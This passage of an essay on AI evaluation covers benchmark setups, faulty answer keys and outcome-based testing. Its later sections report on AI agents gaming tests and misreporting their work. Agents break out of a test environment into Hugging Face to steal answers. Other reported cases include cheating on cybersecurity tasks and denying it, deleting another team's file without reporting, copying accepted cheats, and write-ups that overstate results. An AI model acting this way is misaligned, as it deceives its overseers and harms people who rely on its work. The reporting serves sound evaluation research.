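Evaluators can also raise a score without changing the model. ARC Prize reported that o3's score on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Changing the software around the model can make a much larger difference.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of puzzle games without instructions. At each step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and it must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best frontier model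 scored 0.51% at launch.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

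The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal with the adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2, which is from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The benchmark is saturated in the adapted setup, where all four models score within three points of each other, but it still separates them well in the standard setup. Fable 5.2 trails GPT-6.2 Astra in the adapted setup and leads it in the standard one.

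GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the model mainly lacks memory in the standard setup. Raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum in that setup increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even with the effort set to "none". The adapted runs also used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, on the games that ARC Prize could compare. The model probably spent much of its extra reasoning in the standard setup working out things it had already worked out.

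Tests of a single model show the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model reached 38.3% with two settings changed so that it kept its reasoning and condensed its context. Zeng and colleagues then got 95.35% from the same model with software that has it write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Their score is somewhat inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. The games were also public, so anyone could study them while building the software. Still, the reruns are unlikely to explain a gain of more than 80 points over the official setup.

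Whether such gains should count depends on the purpose of the test. Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if they are open to every customer and the developer did not design them for ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts that different settings make companies' models harder to compare, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. That seems right for someone who wants to know what a model can do in practice, but the standard setup is more useful to a researcher tracking the models themselves.

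Setup and training can also raise scores together. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. For ARC-AGI-3, it ran on a single graphics card for nine hours. The system used files to record which rules it had confirmed and which guesses it had rejected, and one version for each contest also used reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the scores to many such choices rather than to any single component.

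### Questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions that the frontier models of the time got wrong. This filter keeps out easy questions, but it also makes the benchmark look harder than it is. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. If the filter gives the model one attempt, the question has an even chance of getting in. Afterwards, the same model will answer it correctly in half of its attempts, so the score rises without any change in the model. A new model with different weaknesses will gain even more, though it may be no better overall.

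The filter also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. For example, experts might submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. If the models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, the filter keeps the remaining 190 and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, which raises the share with wrong keys from 5% to about 21%. With better models that answer 90% correctly, the share would be about 34%. Questions filtered with stronger models therefore need more careful checking.

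FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

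In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did their own check and reported it in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They put the rate of disputed answers at 18% for a health-focused subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. The error rate therefore depends partly on how much disagreement counts as an error. Even at 18%, a model that always gave the correct answer would lose nearly a fifth of the marks on those questions.

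Coding benchmarks have a similar problem when their tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, even though three experts had approved each one when OpenAI assembled the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One hidden test for pylint, a code-checking tool, checked for a function named "get_annotation". That name wasn't in the task description, so a model that chose a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one task described a single fault in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests also checked fixes for two other faults.

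The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass those legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. By April 2026 the top score was 93.9%, according to a co-creator of the benchmark in a Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. If both figures are right, the leading model passed about 50 of the faulty tasks. Some of these were very difficult but not impossible, and a good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. The other likely explanation is that the model had memorized the original repairs.

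OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and it retracts the recommendation. Pass rates on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the faults made tasks too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

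Tests that reject correct work lower scores, so they can't explain a rapid rise, though they do bring the ceiling closer.

### Evidence of real gains

The clearest way to check for real improvement would be to test the model on new questions, written after its training ended and as difficult as the old ones. Evaluators could match the difficulty by giving both sets to the same people. A model that had learned the skill would score about the same on both sets, while one that had memorised the old questions would do worse on the new ones. Evaluators often don't match the difficulty, however. Early scores on SWE-bench Pro were far below those on SWE-bench Verified, but the Pro tasks were also longer, so evaluators can't use the difference to measure contamination.

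A high score on hidden games is good evidence that a model didn't memorise the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games in the adapted setup. At its maximum effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. That baseline came from tests with about 500 members of the public. The model could still have practised on similar games, since every developer has access to the public ones.

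A new type of test can help expose that kind of practice. On ARC-AGI-1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5%. On ARC-AGI-2 they were still close, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists 72.44% for Sonnet and 2.55% for Inkling. The setups may have differed, but the 70-point gap is larger than the difference between setups for any model in the table above. Sonnet apparently had a broader ability that the older puzzles could not reveal. Most of Inkling's skill seems to have been specific to the older format, though the scores alone can't show whether deliberate practice was the reason.

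Unsolved problems avoid contamination because there is no answer to leak. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, which is partly why OpenAI was puzzled by the model's low official score of 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. Real improvement clearly accounts for a good part of the rise in frontier models' scores, and in this case the benchmark understated what the model could do.

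### Why flawed benchmarks still ranked models well

Benchmarks had many of these faults long before language models. Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt has called them "the mistake that made machine learning". Yet their rankings of models were still reliable. Even CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, put models in largely the same order as ImageNet.

Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points to a likely reason. In the ImageNet period, competitors trained their models on the same data, so the models were similarly prepared for the test. A fault that lowers every model's score by five points makes the scores wrong but doesn't change their ranking. Today evaluators don't know what data a model was trained on, and a weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because it was trained more on similar tasks.

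He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that differences in preparation matter less. This requires access that companies may not grant to outsiders. It also measures which model is best after equal preparation, while most customers use a model as it comes.

Combining many tests into one ranking creates another problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a leaderboard uses the average rank over three tests. Model A comes first and model B second on two of them, and they swap places on the third. A leads, with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two new models do badly on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that test and its average becomes 2. B then leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

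Hardt also doubts that AI graders can replace people once models outperform the humans who test them. AI graders favour their own output, and statistical methods can correct for some of this bias with a small number of human judgments. But when the tested model is at least as good as the grader, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

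## Whether real outcomes are harder to game

Most of the faults that distort benchmark scores start with something an examiner made, such as an answer key that leaks or a hidden test that rejects correct work. People who want to judge AI by real outcomes hope to do without the examiner. Written out as premises, their case goes roughly like this:

1. The world has no answer key, so there is nothing to leak or memorise.
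2. No examiner sets a ceiling on the difficulty, so the test can't become too easy.
3. Nobody can talk a physical result into existence. However good the report on a launch is, the rocket either reached orbit or didn't.
4. An AI that succeeds in the world must therefore have the ability that success there requires.

Musk summed up this argument when he said that reality is the ultimate reasoning test. Other prominent advocates rely on only part of it, and some of their arguments have little to do with gaming.

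### Grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, object to training AI on what they call human prejudgement. An expert reads an AI's health advice or proposed experiment and decides whether it is good before anybody has tried it. Their main concern is that the expert's knowledge then limits the AI, because an AI trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

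They want "grounded rewards" instead, which are signals that come from the environment after the AI has acted. These signals can still be opinions. If an AI suggests a cake recipe, the opinion of someone who has eaten the cake is grounded, while an expert's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement.

The essay is about training, but its reasoning applies equally to tests. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained only on the beliefs of an earlier period. An AI trained on the beliefs of 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and it could have moved beyond them only by making predictions and running experiments. Similarly, an examiner from that period would have marked an answer based on quantum mechanics as wrong.

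Their very broad list of grounded signals includes carbon dioxide levels, energy consumption, profit, exam results and likes, and they also suggest measuring a new material's strength in a simulator. Some of these still depend on whoever designed the test. An exam result depends on an answer key, and a simulator contains only the physics its programmers included.

Silver and Sutton also think grounded signals can be gamed. They propose that users report how satisfied they are, and that the training software use those reports to change which signals count. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set each other once somebody starts gaming them, and add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". People still make the final judgment in this scheme, but they judge results instead of proposals.

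### Utility and growth

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, argues that the world had not changed much, at least judged by economic output, even though AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go, outscored most people on the bar exam and reached gold-medal level in olympiads. Yao calls this the utility problem and considers it the most important problem in AI.

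Even if nobody has gamed a benchmark, its scores can be of little use to an employer, because the test leaves out conditions of real work. For example, most benchmarks give an agent a task and no further contact with a person until it finishes, whereas a customer service worker talks to the customer throughout. Benchmarks also treat their tasks as independent. A software engineer who fixes one bug after another in the same program gets to know the program, but an agent doing the same in a benchmark starts each fix without anything it learned from the earlier ones.

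Yao's remedy is a new kind of test. He mentions Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models, and tau-bench, where a simulated user talks to the agent. Both make the test more like the job, but neither measures real-world outcomes, so Yao is better described as a reformer of benchmarks than as an opponent of them.

Two months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had proposed economic growth as the test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at almost everything. In Patel's *Satya Nadella* (2025), an interview the Dwarkesh Podcast released on February 19, he said of companies announcing that they have reached an AGI milestone, "that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me". He went on, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

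The main concern here is that companies game the test by choosing a milestone and then declaring that they have passed it. An AI company can do little to change growth figures, because government statisticians compile them. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, pointed out that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would mean an extra $10 trillion every year.

However, growth is a poor test of an individual model. It can't show which of two models is more capable, and it depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work. Later in the same interview, Nadella called change management "the real issue" in putting AI to use. If growth in rich countries stayed at the 2% he mentioned, the cause could be weak AI, slow firms or both.

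### What a benchmark score promises

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks people expect more from benchmarks than they ever should have. In a 2026 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, he argued that a saturated benchmark is still informative, even if models score 100% on the day it comes out, because it gives people a number where they previously had only an impression of what models can do.

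But he wants people to apply the number only to tasks like those in the benchmark. A model that does well on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but GPQA was not designed to measure how much the model will help a working scientist.

His colleague Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks, agrees about the caution but is less satisfied with the record. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could solve questions like GPQA's to have much larger effects on the economy than he saw when models were scoring around 50%. OpenAI had presented GDPval, its benchmark of long work tasks, as something like a leading indicator of automation. He guessed that it cost millions of dollars, but its scores did not fully match productivity statistics.

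Adamczewski conceded that his own naivety might explain some of this, but he had several times seen people design a benchmark to capture something broad, only for AI to do very well on it and be less useful than expected. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. If so, better benchmarks will keep having the same problem.

Burnham replied that the GDPval result makes sense to anyone who reads the tasks. Each task comes with the documents it needs, and the model usually returns a single file. He cited Florian Brand, who co-wrote an Epoch AI report on such benchmarks and compares these tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature. AI now does much of that work, which has changed how software engineers spend their days but has not automated the profession. Burnham also thinks the broader prediction was about right, because enormous investment in AI and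 growing revenue from customers are also effects on the world.

A later test supports Adamczewski's claim about the size of the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

This dispute also applies to outcome tests. An AI that runs an office shop at a profit for a month has shown only that it can run that shop in that month. To conclude that it can run shops in general, someone has to generalize from that result, just as people did with GPQA. The problem disappears only if the outcome is itself what somebody wants. Burnham gives the example of an unsolved mathematics problem, whose solution some mathematician would care about even if the model could do nothing else.

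### Tests without a key or a ceiling

If a benchmark has a secret answer key, an AI can cheat by stealing it. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes a prominent case of gaming. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. An AI predicting the outcome of a rocket launch planned for next month couldn't steal the answer, because the launch hasn't happened yet.

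An AI can still give a memorised answer when there is no answer key, though. Suppose an evaluator asks an AI for a medicine that lowers blood pressure, tests its suggestion on patients and finds that it works. If doctors have prescribed that drug for decades, the patients' improvement is real, but the AI has shown only that it can recall a textbook treatment. The first premise therefore supports the argument only if the result is new, and someone has to check that it is.

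Benchmarks can have a high ceiling too. Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, gives an AI the documentation for an existing program and a working copy to experiment with, but not the source code. The AI has to write a program that behaves identically. The programs could in principle range from ten-line commands to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, because the original program defines the correct behaviour at any size.

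Adamczewski intended MirrorCode to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before he released it. The hardest task they had definitely finished by the time of the podcast was a text converter whose original version has about 16,000 lines of code. He estimated that an engineer without AI would need several weeks for it, but stressed that this was a guess. The benchmark still had plenty of room for harder tasks.

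Silver and Sutton give a similar example from training. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, started with around 100,000 formal proofs. It then produced another 100 million by working with software that checks proofs, without needing an expert to judge whether its steps looked promising.

Some real outcomes, however, can saturate just as benchmarks do. A rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't, so once every leading model can design one that does, reaching orbit no longer distinguishes them. Outcomes such as the cost of the launch or the strength of a material usually leave more room for improvement. Evaluators choose which outcome to test, and they can choose one that is too easy.

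### Write-ups and measurements

Epoch AI's InnovationEval test shows the third premise at its strongest. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new technique for training AI models, and the agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Evaluators then compared the improvement the agents achieved with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that technique in a paper the models had never seen.

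*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reported poor results. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 produced 2%. The agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were, which the newsletter summary of the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) notes in its subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Somebody grading only the write-ups could easily have given the agents too much credit. A persuasive answer to an essay question can earn marks it doesn't deserve, because the text is the work being graded. The agents' work here was a training technique that achieved 15% of the gain, and good writing could not change that result.

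However, measuring outcomes did not rule out help from prior knowledge. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique did better on the task, though they didn't fully solve it. Their improvements were just as measurable as the earlier ones but are weaker evidence that the models can invent something.

### Fooling the instrument

Most outcome tests measure results indirectly. Engineers judge an orbit from tracking data, and doctors judge a medicine from blood tests and patients' reports. An AI that makes these measurements look better gets credit even if it hasn't improved the result.

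The best-known example is from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with human feedback. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal, and the training software reinforced behaviour like that in the clips they chose. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it held its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look to the viewers as if it had a grip. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

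Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an older case in 2002, an attempt to evolve an oscillator, which is a circuit that generates a steady, repeating signal. A program tested many arrangements of transistors on physical hardware, measured the output of each, and made variations on the most successful. Some of the successful circuits were acting as radios, amplifying a signal they picked up from a nearby computer instead of generating their own.

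The radio is the more troubling of these cases for anyone who trusts physical measurement. The people watching the robot were mistaken about what had happened, but the measurement of the circuit was accurate, and the voltage was rising and falling as it should. The experimenters' mistake was to assume that a circuit with the right output must be generating it. They would have found out otherwise if they had moved the circuit away from the computer.

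Software speed tests can also be gamed, because even an accurate time is meaningless if the program hasn't done the work. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that it said wrote much faster code for graphics chips. Outside programmers soon found that some of the gains weren't real, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the software that checked the results.

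A 2026 experiment posted on the forum LessWrong also used a measured time as its target. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to shorten the time needed to train a neural network on a single graphics card to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an old set of tiny pictures. The post's title gives the result, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. "Sota" means state of the art, and specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose. Fable 5 was the best of the three at both the real task and gaming it, which is a bad sign for the hope that gaming will fade as models improve.

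Instruments that are good enough for ordinary use can fail badly when an AI tries many candidates. Suppose an instrument passes every design that works and wrongly passes one in 200 of those that don't. An engineer who builds one design with an even chance of success can trust a pass, since only about one in 200 passes will be wrong. Now suppose an AI generates 10,000 designs, of which only one in 1,000 works. The instrument passes the 10 good designs and about 50 bad ones, so about five out of six passes are wrong, even though its error rates haven't changed.

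Selection alone can cause this, as it did with the radio, even if the AI has no intention to deceive. A second instrument with the same error rate would cut the 50 bad designs to 0.25 on average, so usually none would survive. But this works only if the two instruments err independently. The same robot hand would have blocked the view of a second camera right beside the first.

### How often agents cheat

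Researchers also call this kind of behaviour reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, now shows how often 20 models do it. Each model's figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

In December 2026, the share of runs in which models cheated ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

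Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, for at least 125 runs per model, and 0.8% of 125 is a single run. The order of the few models with the lowest cheating rates could therefore be luck, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is too large to be luck. Some very capable models are among those that cheated least, which is encouraging because it means that high ability and frequent cheating don't have to go together.

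A genuine result isn't always a success. In one of Faisal's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The space really was free afterwards, and any instrument would have confirmed it. Whoever set the goal had also wanted the other team's work left alone, but only the space was measured.

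Cheating can raise scores a lot. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under each of three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the models had properly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the true figure.

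Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own systems.

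Kouremetis contrasts these figures with an earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Different models, rules and detection methods may each explain part of the gap. NIST had people confirm each case that its software flagged, and cautions that the software may have missed others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also searches its records with an AI monitor and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

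Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't solve this problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in the institute's study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

A measured cheating rate can be wrong in the same ways as any other measurement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by building known weaknesses into the tasks, so that software can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. An agent that uses a different weakness could still go unnoticed.

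Agents also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% still cheated if an AI reviewer had rejected it.

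Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In outcome tests where many agents share one business or laboratory and read each other's work, their results are not independent. If one agent finds a way to game the measurement, many of the others will probably do the same.

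Using outcomes for training, as Musk and Silver and Sutton propose, carries a further risk, because a flawed outcome measure can then make the model worse as well as give it a wrong score. If a model can score well by cheating, training will reinforce the cheating. Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA.

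### When a real result is good evidence

The claim that the world has no answer key is true of results that nobody has produced before, and the claim about difficulty is true of outcomes that can keep improving. Neither claim depends on the test being physical. It is also true that nobody can produce a result just by talking, but this helps evaluators much less than it seems to, because they have only measurements to go by. A favorable measurement is strong evidence of success if three conditions hold.

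The instrument that measures the outcome has to be independent of the AI and, ideally, of the company that made it. Its mistakes should also be unrelated to those of any other instrument in the test. An AI that can change the records, sensor or account the evaluator reads can improve the reading without doing the work. This is harder to prevent outside a laboratory, because an AI needs some access to do a real job. To manage a shop, for example, it has to be able to set prices and issue refunds.

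Finally, the measured goal has to be close to what people want. Checking the instrument's accuracy would not have caught the agent that deleted another team's file, because even an accurate instrument can't make up for a requirement that the evaluator forgot to include.

The table applies these conditions to five of the signals Silver and Sutton suggest. The possible failures and checks are illustrations, not findings from their essay.

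| Signal | How it could improve without the desired result | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's reported pain | The patient gives the answer that the assistant seems to want | A nurse who doesn't know what treatment the patient had asks again |
| Language exam results | The student learns the exam format | A conversation with a native speaker |
| Sales | The AI sells below cost | Profit after refunds, from the bank's records |
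| Strength in a materials simulator | The design exploits an error in the simulator | Another laboratory breaks a physical sample |
| Carbon dioxide level | A local sensor moves to cleaner air | Readings from stations that other people run |

Musk's rocket does well by these standards. People outside the company can track it, the AI that designed it can't alter their readings, and reaching orbit is most of what the customer is paying for. His medicine is a harder case because a drug can improve a blood test without helping patients live longer, and a trial that measures survival takes much longer. A business is harder still if the AI keeps the accounts, and the business's profit can rise through conduct the owner would never have allowed.

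A computer-checked proof of an unsolved problem can meet all three conditions without involving the physical world. The proof checker runs separately from the model, the model can't change the checker's result, and the theorem is what mathematicians wanted, provided that someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a profit figure that an AI shopkeeper reports about its own shop, even though the profit figure comes from trade with real customers.

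## Tests in laboratories and on built machines

In most laboratory tests of AI, the AI proposes a design, such as a molecule or a recipe for a ceramic powder. People or robots make it, an instrument measures it, and an evaluator compares the measurement with a threshold, preferably one chosen before anyone saw the data. In many laboratories, the AI then uses the result to propose the next design.

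A problem at any step can make the test misleading. The AI may propose something that chemists already know, or something the equipment can't make. A robot may dispense the wrong volume, so that a good design fails. The instrument may respond to something other than the product, as it did with the circuit that picked up a nearby computer's signal. The threshold for success may be too lenient, or an evaluator may choose it after seeing that the results meet it. So a failed experiment doesn't always count against the AI, and a successful one may depend a lot on the people who set it up.

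### Predicted and designed proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and laboratories can spend years determining it. Since 1994, a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested whether software can predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Independent assessors then compare the contestants' predictions with the measured shapes without knowing who made them.

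For the main score, assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one. They calculate the share of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and average the four shares. If the shares are 70%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the score is 87.5. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, has treated a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, since measured shapes contain errors too.

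In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. It could not have memorised the answers, because they were unpublished, but it had learned from about 170,000 published structures, some of them of related proteins. These scores left little room for improvement, and later rounds put more weight on harder problems, such as how several proteins fit together. A test against physical measurements can therefore saturate in much the same way as a written one.

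Some measurements were unfinished when the predictions came in. The group led by Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, had failed for about a decade to interpret its X-ray data on one of the 2020 proteins. AlphaFold's prediction let the group solve the structure in half an hour. The measured shape was therefore not fully independent of the predicted one, though a badly wrong prediction would probably not have fitted the X-ray data.

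In protein design contests, unlike in CASP, the proteins don't already exist and have to be made. In late 2024 Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins, invited people to design one that binds to EGFR, a receptor involved in several cancers. It chose 400 designs from more than 1,000 entries and managed to make 378 of them, of which 53 bound to the receptor.

About 13% of the tested designs therefore worked, but that rate depends on which entries the company picked as well as on the software that designed them. The strongest binder was a modified piece of cetuximab, an approved cancer drug, and bound about eight times as tightly as cetuximab itself. That is a useful improvement, but it is weaker evidence that software can design a strong binder from scratch than the binding figure alone suggests.

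### Cheaper protein from an automated laboratory

In a six-month project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, OpenAI had GPT-5 complete the whole experimental loop six times. The project aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The reaction mixture contains lysate (the contents of burst bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate each sample's yield from its brightness.

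In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues reported a cost of $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published mixture. The yield rose by 27%. The table shows how GPT-5 and the staff divided the work.

| Part of the work | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Which salts, sugars and other chemicals to mix, and how much of each | GPT-5 |
| Which new chemicals to try | GPT-5 suggested them, and staff bought those on sale |
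| Amounts of lysate and DNA | Staff, who kept both fixed |
| Design of the DNA and preparation of the lysate | Staff, who changed both after the third round |
| Instructions for the robots | Staff |
| Analysis of the results and plans for the next round | GPT-5 |

The fixed amounts matter because lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the old mixture's cost. The new mixtures contained 25% lysate by volume and 5 units of DNA, down from 30% and 8.7 units in the old one.

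The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this saved. The old mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams. The new one cost $422 per gram and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, which comes to about $1,283 per litre. Of the $393 difference, about $328 came from lysate and DNA and only about $65 from the chemicals that GPT-5 chose. If only the amounts of lysate and DNA had changed, the cost would have been about $562 per gram, so the quantities that people had set account for about half of the saving per gram. If the calculation starts with the yield and the chemicals instead, their share is about two-fifths.

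GPT-5's mixtures still account for part of the higher yield, because they used less lysate, which would normally produce less protein. But some of the increase may have come from Ginkgo's own DNA and lysate, because the figures for the old mixture came from another laboratory's published results. Running both mixtures side by side with the same lysate would show how much.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when several things changed at once. GPT-5 gained a computer, internet access, more detailed laboratory data and the paper describing the mixture it was trying to beat. The improved DNA and lysate also came into use. Nobody can tell from the results which change mattered most. GPT-5 had suggested some of the paper's key ingredients before it saw the paper, which is decent evidence that it wasn't just copying.

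The container affected yield more than any recipe did. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes and 0.29 in the 384-well plates that the robots used, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the plates. GPT-5 searched for mixtures using the plates, while the headline cost comes from tubes that staff filled by hand. However, the result does not rest on a single lucky sample, since six of the best mixtures cost between $422 and $470 per gram when retested in tubes.

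Of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed and the laboratory ran, two had serious flaws. In one, GPT-5's code used the wrong number to convert nanolitres to microlitres, which left every sample with only glucose and ribose. The count excludes designs that checking software rejected before they were run. Because of these rejections, the team generated twice as many designs as it needed.

The project also shows that an AI grader's opinion of an experiment may be a poor predictor of its result. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling over the next two rounds, when the team stopped using scores. Smith and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because the scores had also helped decide which designs to run, and the team may never have tested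 the lowest-scoring ones.

When the team used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, six reached a yield high enough to see with a standard laboratory method. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the cost result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work needed human oversight.

### The A-Lab dispute

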